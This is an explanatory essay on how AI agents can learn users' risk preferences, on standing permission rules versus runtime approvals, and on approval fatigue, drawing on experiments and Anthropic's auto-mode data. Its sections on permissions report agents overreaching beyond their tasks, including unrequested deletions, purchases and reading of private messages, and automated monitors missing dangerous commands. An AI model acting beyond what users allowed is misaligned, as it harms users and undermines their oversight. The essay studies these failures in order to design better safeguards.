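The subjects' prompts seem to have left too much out. They averaged 239 characters, or a couple of sentences, while Claude's averaged 1,546. The subjects used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. The quality of the writer also matters. Prompts that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote from the choices scored only 71%, and when GPT-5.4 worked from Claude's prompts instead, it scored 74%.

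An agent could therefore draft an instruction from the owner's past choices and ask her to correct it. But the draft would also be a suggested answer, and the autocomplete experiments give some reason to think she would move towards it.

Even when an instruction is clear, the model has to work out what it means in dollars. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. They asked the models how much she would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make her indifferent between two. If a model estimates that she would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost the same, it should also estimate that the second must become $100 cheaper to make her indifferent. The models' answers persistently failed checks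 of this kind, and no single utility function could reproduce them. So a user with perfectly stable preferences could write them down and still get an agent that violates procedure invariance on her behalf.

### Allais patterns and the choice of agent

Six of the 13 lottery choices were tests for violations of expected utility theory like the one Allais found. Suppose a subject prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so under the theory she should still prefer the chance of $30. Many people switch to the chance of $40, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

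Allais's own problem shows the common consequence effect, in which many people change their preference when both options lose the same 89% chance of $1 million. Ellis and Huang counted both effects and their reverses, so each subject could show up to four effects. A quarter of subjects showed none, and 23% showed three or four.

For subjects with none of these patterns, the choices had no clear advantage over the prompt. Each additional pattern lowered the prompt's score by 4.1 percentage points and the choices' score by 2.6. By this estimate, for someone with all four patterns, an agent would predict 61% of decisions from her prompt and 68% from her choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain. A subject who follows expected utility theory needs to describe only how she values money, while one who gives certainty extra weight must also notice and describe that.

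The choices worked better for 46% of subjects, the prompt for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects could not tell which would work better for them. Before making the new choices, each had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that later did better, which is not reliably different from a coin flip. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the wrong picks came mainly from wrong expectations. Users would therefore be poorly informed if a settings page had them choose whether an agent should follow their instructions or learn from their choices.

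A product may have both written instructions and a record of the user's past choices, and the two will sometimes disagree. In the experiment, the two Claude agents made different predictions about a quarter of the time. When Claude was given both the prompt and the choices in those cases, it followed the prompt 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. A user who switches models could find that the new one follows her unchanged instructions less often when they conflict with her past choices.

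### Five classes instead of a precise number

Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the sources of data on risk attitudes and took a less favourable view of lotteries. They asked whether each source is valid (it measures the attitude it is supposed to measure) and reliable (it gives consistent results).

Some consider real behaviour more valid than hypothetical choices. An investment agent, for example, could study its user's past trades, which are the same kind of action it will take for her. But a record of purchases may not show which alternatives the user considered. Someone who has always bought nonrefundable tickets may like the savings, or may never have noticed the refundable fare.

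Hypothetical lotteries are a worse guide to people's risk preferences. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they played for real money, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. People's answers to hypothetical lotteries may therefore overstate how much risk they would accept, especially when the possible losses are large.

Asking users about particular past events also has problems, because people remember a missed flight better than the ones they caught. Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in Dohmen's general question about willingness to take risks, which gets fairly steady answers. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans and related experiments, those answers also helped predict how people behaved in gambles for real money.

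One proposal is to sort users into five classes by their answers on a 0 to 10 risk scale. For an international flight, for example, a travel agent would get users to the airport six hours early if they answered 0 or 1, three hours early if they answered 4 to 6, and one hour early if they answered 9 or 10. The agent could then adjust to each user's behaviour and feedback on travel, but what it learned would not affect the user's investments.

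Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this to work better than learning alone, but they haven't tested it. The argument for it is that a detailed model fitted to noisy answers partly fits the noise. The loss from using it may also be small, since R has little effect on the best cap unless errors are rare. However, someone at the company must decide that "cautious" means a cap of $60, and that decision may matter more than the user's answer.

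A company could also guess the class from a user's profile instead of asking, but the guess may be unreliable. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had two small language models classify 400 invented people. The models labelled at least 90% of the women risk-averse, but at most a quarter of the men. Women are somewhat more cautious than men on average, but the actual gap is much smaller. Today's far more capable models may do better, though a guess from age and sex would still be wrong about many individuals.

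### Where the two accounts conflict

Ellis and Huang find that lottery choices work better than words, while Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer a question in words. Much of the apparent conflict arises because they want to predict different things. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, lottery choices predicted further lottery choices in the same session, which lasted 27 minutes on average. Clatterbuck and colleagues want a measure that still works months later, when the agent is booking flights.

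A person writing a prompt has to explain how to choose between lotteries, while a person answering the general question only has to place themselves on a scale. No agent in the experiment worked from the general question, so the results don't show whether such an agent would have done better than one that worked from a person's choices.

The experiment's subjects played for money, so the objection to hypothetical lotteries doesn't apply there either. A company that copied the lotteries into a settings page would face that objection unless it paid its users to answer.

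Sources disagree about how far to trust a user's own description of her risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues see prompts as a promising way to convey a risk attitude, but accept that they fail when a user doesn't know her attitude or can't describe it. The experiment suggests that people often have this problem, even when they can look at their own choices while they write.

They also disagree about how finely to calibrate an agent. Ellis and Huang tailor each agent to one person's choices, with some success. But a formula with one number per person did as well as any other method, so sorting people into five classes by that number might lose little accuracy. An experiment could test this by adding an agent that is given only the subject's class.

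In a different setting, rating chatbot replies, Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found little benefit from personal information. They analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated replies from several models. A general model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People did differ in lasting ways, but they typically had only six conversations each, too few to show how any one person differed.

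The same data support using specific instructions rather than general ones. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating other replies, but the relative importance they gave to the broad qualities did not predict that weight. By analogy, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" may be more useful to an agent than "be careful with my money".

### From one domain to another

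An agent that books travel, manages savings and sends email would need to determine whether a user's attitude to risk in one area applies in the others. In Dohmen's survey, people rated their willingness to take risks in driving, money, sport, health and their career. The ratings correlated at about 0.5, so a person's rating in one area accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another. That is enough for a first guess, but the guess will be wrong for many people. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention someone who leaves little time to catch a flight but is very cautious with retirement savings.

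*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested whether risk measures predict what kind of advice people want. The 547 participants took a 30-question survey about activities such as skydiving, and chose between lotteries and sure payments for real money. Of these, 254 also described two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay to train for a new career. They then compared a reply from Grok 4.20, a relatively bold model, with one from the more cautious GPT 5.6 Terra.

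People whose survey answers showed more willingness to take risks tended to prefer the bolder advice. Their lottery choices didn't predict which advice they preferred. The other 293 people wrote replies to someone else's dilemmas, and neither measure predicted how risky their advice was. This supports Clatterbuck and colleagues' view of what carries over between areas, and it is consistent with the finding that lottery choices predict other lottery choices. But people risk nothing by preferring bold advice, and the result might not hold for those who have to act on the advice.

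Fish and colleagues also gave the tests to 54 language models and analysed the 29 that were capable and consistent enough. Again, survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was better than lottery choices, which had no predictive value. Most Anthropic models looked fairly bold on the survey but cautious in lotteries. Claude Opus 5, for instance, rated whitewater rafting 5 out of 7, yet recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. When the stakes were small, many models just calculated the average payoffs and picked the option with the higher one.

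These tendencies matter when an agent has little information about its user. Fish and colleagues detected no link between the survey score of a dilemma's writer and how risky the models' advice was, although their estimate doesn't rule out a modest one. A model that sees only the user's request may therefore apply its own usual level of caution. In that case, a company that changes the model behind its agent also changes the agent's default attitude to risk.

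### When a risk label affects other choices

Storing the user's risk class as a sentence in the model's instructions can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with risk. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play invented users. They changed one stated trait, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice also changed, such as the choice between an orange and a grey phone case.

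The choices often changed, which isn't surprising when the model has no information about the user's taste in colours, so the researchers added a sentence about it. When that sentence gave a definite preference, choices still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of 477 invented scenarios. When it stated that the user had no preference, choices shifted that much in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, but their choices didn't reflect it.

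Another test had 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the instructions said that the brochure colours were random. Ren and colleagues measured how much more often a risk-seeking user picked the volatile fund than a risk-averse user did. The difference was 95 percentage points when the volatile fund had the brighter brochure and 69.5 when the stable fund had it. Both figures are averages over five models, two of which were hardly affected by the colours.

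The researchers traced most of the unwanted influence to the moment when the model compares the options and refers back to the sentence about risk. Blocking that step greatly reduced the influence on unrelated choices, but blocking it completely also removed about 97% of the sentence's intended effect on risky choices. Written instructions to limit the trait to relevant choices were also unreliable. In ten-turn conversations, one such instruction reduced the unwanted influence in all eight commercial models tested, but only three kept it small throughout without weakening the intended effect.

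The study had no human subjects, and its most detailed tests used models much smaller than those behind leading agents. Its results are still a reason to leave the user's risk class out of the model's instructions unless a task calls for it. Ordinary software could include the risk class when the agent is choosing a fare but not when it is choosing a suitcase. This would also help enforce the rule that an agent should use what it learns about travel only for travel.

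### What a correct prediction leaves open

Ellis and Huang count an agent as right when it picks what the subject picks next. This test is clear, but subjects may make choices they would not defend. Most of the students who reversed their preferences in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real bets changed an answer when challenged. An agent could have scored well by reproducing their original answers, including the ones they later changed.

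The next choice can also depend on what the screen shows. Suppose a company shows an example of $500 beside every box for entering a spending cap, and the owner enters $300 for hotels. An agent that predicts $300 for her next cap may be right, though she might have entered $150 if she had seen no example. As the agent learns from her answers more accurately, it also reproduces the effect of the example more closely.

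A company could check how much an agent has learned from the way choices are presented by changing the wording, order or example between the choices it learns from and those it has to predict. If the agent's accuracy falls sharply, much of what it learned probably came from the presentation.

A user may not want her agent to copy her past choices, even if those choices stay the same on every screen. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences and those revealed by behaviour from "deep" preferences, which would best satisfy a person's values. They set deep preferences aside as the hardest to elicit. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices conflict, for example because she gives too much weight to the present. A user who always pays extra for next-day delivery may have written "choose the cheapest shipping" because she wants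 to stop.

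## Whether limits set in advance hold when the agent acts

A user who writes "choose the cheapest shipping" because she wants to stop paying for speed has stated a preference but hasn't committed herself to it. If the agent asks at checkout whether she would like the parcel tomorrow, she can still say yes.

### Preference and commitment

Unlike a preference, a commitment restricts what a person can do later. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, define a commitment device as an arrangement a person enters into to make it easier to carry out her own plans. Breaking a soft device has only psychological consequences, while other devices impose actual penalties. An agent's standing rules also vary in how firmly they bind the user. If software enforces a "never" rule, the user has to go back to the settings to undo it. An "allow" rule also settles future cases, but an "ask"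 rule leaves each decision until the agent is about to act.

People want to commit themselves only if they at least partly foresee changing their minds, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A first-time user who expects to judge every request sensibly therefore has little reason to choose "never" over "ask".

Sticking to a rule isn't always right, though. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Someone who drops a rule because she has learned something relevant is not weak-willed in this sense. Holton thinks a resolution resists temptation because it combines an intention to act with a second intention not to abandon the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as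 the first. Enforcing a rule in software avoids this problem but also blocks reasonable exceptions.

### A simulated day with three permission designs

In August 2026, Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether standing rules restrain an agent better than runtime approvals do. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 airport ride, were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks.

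One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, an automated reviewer (a language model) let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. A third group of 35 set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. No rule was preselected. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

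The standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants who decided every action blocked 60% of the overreach, those with automated review blocked 54%, and those with standing rules blocked 40%. The adjusted difference between deciding every action and using standing rules was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

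Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Together they faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules prompted participants about the other 199, and they approved 133, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

The categories may have been too broad for firmer rules. A "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride, and the "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" for that category would have blocked nothing necessary. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

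The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreach action | Decided every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
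| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

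The last column leaves out participants whose rule had already decided the action, so those who saw a prompt may have been more willing to approve. This can't explain the whole difference. Even if every action that never reached a prompt counts as a refusal, participants with standing rules approved 133 of 245 actions (54%), compared with 40% in the group that decided every action.

Yan can't say why they approved more. Zheng and colleagues found that people checked a topic less carefully after answering a clarifying question about it, and the same may have happened here. Participants may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk. They rated their control over the assistant highly in all three groups, so they apparently didn't notice the weaker protection.

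Participants had answered two questions about each category before the day began. In 22 cases, a participant who later set standing rules answered both questions with "do it automatically" or both with "never". Participants set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases, and chose "ask" in ten of the others. At runtime, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never commit. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. None of these approvals broke a rule, because the rule in each case was "ask". Overall, outcomes under standing rules matched people's earlier answers no better than outcomes under automated review did.

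The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. Once the time spent setting the rules is included, they saved about 13 seconds in total, a difference that could be due to chance. Over weeks of use the saving would probably grow, since the user sets the rules only once.

The comparison between groups was not fully randomized. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited only for the standing-rules group to enlarge it, so 19 of its 35 members joined outside the original random assignment. Among participants from the original assignment, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group that decided every action was even larger, at 25.0 points. The standing-rules group's gap with the automated-review group, 14.5 points in the full sample, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The session took only about 11 minutes, and no participant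 could lose real money or files.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Most of the evidence concerns software developers, whose agents may ask for permission hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This difference doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, since an attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Plans also give people more to disagree with, and they are easy to reject because the work hasn't started.

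A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

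Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. If a risk-neutral user catches only 5% of mistakes, then by the earlier calculation a question about a $200 ticket with a 1% chance of error is worth $0.10 to them.

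The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

People catch far more threats when they know what to look for. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer's blog post, analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The game warned players about threats, and they caught about two thirds of them. This is a poor estimate of everyday performance because about a third of the game's commands were threats, a much higher share than in ordinary work. But the result suggests that many of Anthropic's testers missed the danger because they weren't looking for it.

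Fatigue may also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their records to 36.8% in the second. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

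Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. The fall in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve. Yu and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had fewer errors, reviewers could sensibly have checked it less closely.

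Some developers say they become less careful about an agent's permission requests over time, but most say they are more cautious when a request is risky or doesn't fit the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Among the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

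These are self-reports, and people may not notice when their attention slips. In the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, even though the two groups were different people.

Fatigue can also change the standing rules people write. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" before seeing any prompts, but many of these developers had seen a great many by the time they chose "allow". Users who cautiously choose "ask" may therefore replace it later because of the prompts it produces.

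Experienced users may still supervise the agent, but in a different way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. A user who steps in after a mistake can fix a bad edit to a document, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

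### A new default for Claude

Anthropic used its data to justify removing most of the prompts. Claude Code originally asked about every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That announcement introduced the automated check, called auto mode, as an optional preview on March 24, and it became available to all users on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, though users who had set a different default would keep it. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

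When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Since many people keep the default, this change probably affects more users than any improvement to the prompts' wording would.

The October extension applies well beyond programming, but the published data cover only Claude Code. Anthropic also benefits when its agents work longer without stopping, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Besides the test, Anthropic cites data from real sessions to support the change. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode,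 so the two groups of sessions may have involved different people and different work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He notes that auto mode's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks hidden in outside content. In an earlier evaluation, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That article warned that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The warning is compatible with Willison's point about approval requests, because the newer data show that most people don't review carefully.

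In auto mode, the user's own rules still apply before the automated check, except for "allow" rules so broad that almost any command would skip the check. Auto mode suspends those rules until the user switches to another mode. This probably makes users safer, but it means the company can decide that a limit the user set in advance is too loose to follow.

### Three readings of an approval

Suppose the shopping agent's owner has told it not to book anything nonrefundable. On a busy afternoon, the agent finds a nonrefundable room for $180 near her meeting and asks whether to make an exception. She taps "approve". Her approval has at least three possible explanations.

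The user may be tired when the agent asks for approval. If this is her thirtieth prompt of the day and she approves it without reading it, her approval is not evidence of what she wants, and the rule she set in advance is still the better guide.

Or she may have learned something since she wrote the rule, such as that the meeting can't move and that every refundable room costs $90 more. In that case, her approval is the better guide for this booking, but it isn't a reason to abandon the rule for other trips.

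Finally, the prompt may have led her to form a new preference. If it began with "last room near your meeting", she may have thought mainly about location, which she had never weighed against the chance of a refund. If it had begun with "you can't get your money back", she might have refused. Even so, her rule doesn't automatically take priority over her approval, because she may have formed the rule in the same way when she set up the agent.

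Fatigue is a poor explanation for most of the results of Yan's experiment. Participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided every action, yet they approved more overreach. They also distinguished between actions, since all 31 who saw the request to call the airport approved it, but fewer than half approved the public post.

Some participants had better information at runtime. The early questions referred to an unspecified "add-on or pass", while the runtime prompt named a $25 lounge pass. But the early questions specified that the user had not asked for the action, and the prompts left this out. A participant who said "never" to an assistant reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch" might later have approved "Read your private messages" because nothing reminded her that she hadn't asked. That would fit the third explanation, although the early question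 and the prompt aren't strictly equivalent.

Outside the laboratory, prompts may give users even less information, so a decision made at runtime isn't always better informed than a rule set in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, prompts had shown the user a command but not its effect on the files.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying the prompts at random. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

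| Change | Fatigue | Better information | Preference formed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts beforehand | More approvals, even of bad actions | Little effect | Little effect |
| A new relevant fact, such as the price of other rooms | Little effect | Approvals follow the fact | Approvals may change |
| Different wording, same facts | Little effect | Little effect | Approvals change |
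| A calm review later, with the rule and all the facts | She often regrets approving | She usually stands by it | Her answer depends on how the review is worded |

The causes can also combine, since a tired user may rely more on the first few words of a prompt. Researchers could test this by changing the wording both early and late in a session. Companies already have some of the data needed for this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how users' acceptance rates shift as they tire, which would help detect fatigue but would not separate the other two explanations. At the end of Yan's study, participants marked each action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Yan's paper doesn't report their answers, which would show how many approvals people regretted within minutes.

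A user's reasons for approving an action matter most when a system learns from approvals. Yan suggests that an agent could notice a pattern, such as repeated approval of messages to one person, and propose a narrow "allow" rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and shouldn't by themselves count as evidence of what the user wants in future. Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where a reviewer failed to stop a dangerous action, it had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action.

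Asking the user to confirm a proposed rule reduces this risk only if she reads the proposal. A busy user may approve it as automatically as she approves other prompts, and this approval would cover every later message to that recipient. The system could instead save its proposals for a weekly review, when she isn't waiting for the agent to finish something.

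## When a limit expresses the user's considered values

A weekly review gives the user time to think about a rule, but her answer may still depend on how the review page words the question. A company needs a standard that some limits would fail before it can call a limit the user's own. A considered value is a preference that the user still endorses after learning the relevant facts, the alternatives and how the system obtained her answer. A preference she constructed on the spot can meet this definition, and a lifelong preference can fail it, for example because it depends on a false belief.

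### Five tests

A company could check a user's $500 spending cap against this definition in five ways.

| Test | How to run it | How a poor limit could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask her to predict how often the agent will interrupt her and what its mistakes will cost | She repeats the figures without having thought about which outcome she prefers |
| Reframing | Ask again about losses instead of gains, or about what to block instead of what to allow | She remembers her first answer and repeats it |
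| Stability | Ask again after a month, without showing the old cap | She has grown used to the cap |
| Reasons | Ask what the cap is for, and check whether it does that job | She makes up a reason that fits the cap |
| Endorsement | Tell her which suggestion she saw and what other users saw, then ask whether she wants to keep the cap | She keeps it to avoid going through the setup again |

A limit can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the remedy depends on which one it fails. If a user believes that the agent almost never makes mistakes, her limit fails the knowledge test, and the company should tell her the error rate. The owner's cap in the interview described earlier failed the reasons test because it would have let the agent book a nonrefundable room but stopped it from buying a coat she could return. She needed a different kind of rule rather than a different number.

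The stability test works only if the company varies the conditions under which it asks. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, whatever time of day it would arrive. Similarly, a user who always reviews her settings late in the evening might give the same answer every month but a different one if asked at breakfast.

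*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research finding that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A first-time user's preference about a cap is probably both. If she gives the same figure a month later, she may have come to like the cap because she chose it. If her answer changes, she may have a good reason, such as having lost her job or learned something about the agent.

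### One user, two caps

Suppose the owner makes ten purchases a month that cost between $50 and $500, with an average price of $150. The agent gets 1% of them wrong, each mistake wastes the whole price, and she catches 60% of mistakes when the agent asks. With a $50 cap, the agent asks about all ten purchases, which saves her $9 a month on average. With a $500 cap, it asks about none.

If the setup page suggests a $50 cap, the user accepts it and explains that she would rather answer a few questions than lose money. If it suggests $500, she accepts that and explains that an assistant that asks ten times a month isn't much help. In both cases she knows the figures, and she keeps her cap after learning that a computer picked the suggestion at random.

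Both caps pass the knowledge and endorsement tests, and both would probably pass the stability test. Both also fit her reasons. Ignoring risk aversion, the lower cap is better for her if an interruption costs her less than $0.90, which is just under three minutes at $20 an hour, and the higher cap is better if it costs more. She has never put a price on an interruption, so she could honestly give either explanation.

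The result of the reframing test depends on when the company runs it. Once a user has settled on a $500 cap, she may keep it under any wording. A stricter version tests whether she would have chosen the same cap after seeing a different first screen. If she would have chosen a different cap, both caps fail. The company can't run this version on one person, because she can see a first screen only once. It can only compare groups of users who saw different screens.

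Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, studied advance directives, the documents in which people state what medical care they want if they become unable to decide. They randomly gave 132 patients with incurable lung and chest diseases one of three legally valid forms, with either comfort care, life extension, or nothing preselected. Among patients who completed the forms, 77% chose comfort care when it was preselected, 61% when nothing was, and 43% when life extension was.

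A researcher then phoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Two of the 95 patients who had returned a form wanted to reconsider, and neither changed their choices about care. Two months later, satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

Because the researchers assigned the forms at random, the gap between 77% and 43% suggests that at least a third of these patients would have chosen comfort care on one form but not on the other. Hardly anyone changed their mind after hearing about the defaults, so many patients would apparently have stood by either choice. The estimate is rough because each group completed only about 30 forms. Some patients may also have kept their answers because changing them meant completing a new form, with two witnesses or a notary. Still, if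 people can endorse either of two plans for the end of their lives, a shopper might also endorse either of two spending caps.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can use the owner's case to argue that there is nothing for an agent to be aligned with:

1. A limit is a user's true limit only if her considered values favour it over every incompatible limit.
2. With full knowledge, the owner would endorse a $50 cap after one suggestion and a $500 cap after another.
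3. Her considered values therefore favour neither cap over the other.
4. So neither cap is her true limit, and an agent that is supposed to follow "the" limit she prefers has no target.

The third premise does not follow from the second. Endorsing a cap can mean that it is acceptable or that it is the best one available. If the company shows the user both caps side by side, with their consequences, she may pick $500 every time, whatever the order and wording. She would then prefer $500, and her endorsement of $50 would have meant only that she found it acceptable. The sceptic's argument applies only to users whose choice between the two also depends on how the page presents them. Such users probably exist, given how people behave in other elicitation experiments, but a company should make the comparison before it concludes that a particular user is one of them.

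The sceptic's argument doesn't fully succeed even for such a user, because her values rule out many limits without picking one exact number. She would reject a cap of $1 because the agent would be useless, and a cap of $50,000 because one mistake could ruin her. She would also refuse to let the agent delete her family photographs, whatever the page suggested. An agent with a $50,000 cap would clearly be misaligned with her, although nobody could say whether $50 or $500 was the right figure.

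### Recovering a latent preference

Some economists would reply that the owner does have one true limit and that errors in her answers hide it. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to recover it preference purification. The economist treats inconsistencies in a person's choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them.

The formulas that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed for correcting biased answers belong to this approach. Infante and colleagues illustrate them with a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but gave contradictory answers. An analyst can use the formulas to correct the answers and then work out which treatment is best under expected utility theory. Purification is most useful in a case like this, because the doctor must act and can't ask the patient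 new questions.

Purification also works well when there is an independent standard for what counts as a mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies selling the same product at different tariffs. We can fairly safely assume that customers want to pay less for the same energy, so someone who accidentally picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. A user's belief about an agent's error rate can similarly be checked against the actual rate. If she expects errors in 5% of purchases and the true rate is 1%, the company can correct her. In the earlier table, this correction raised the cautious user's best cap from $15 to $61.

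No such standard exists for a user's feelings about losses. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would remove the effect of loss aversion, but a user on a tight budget may believe that losses should count for more.

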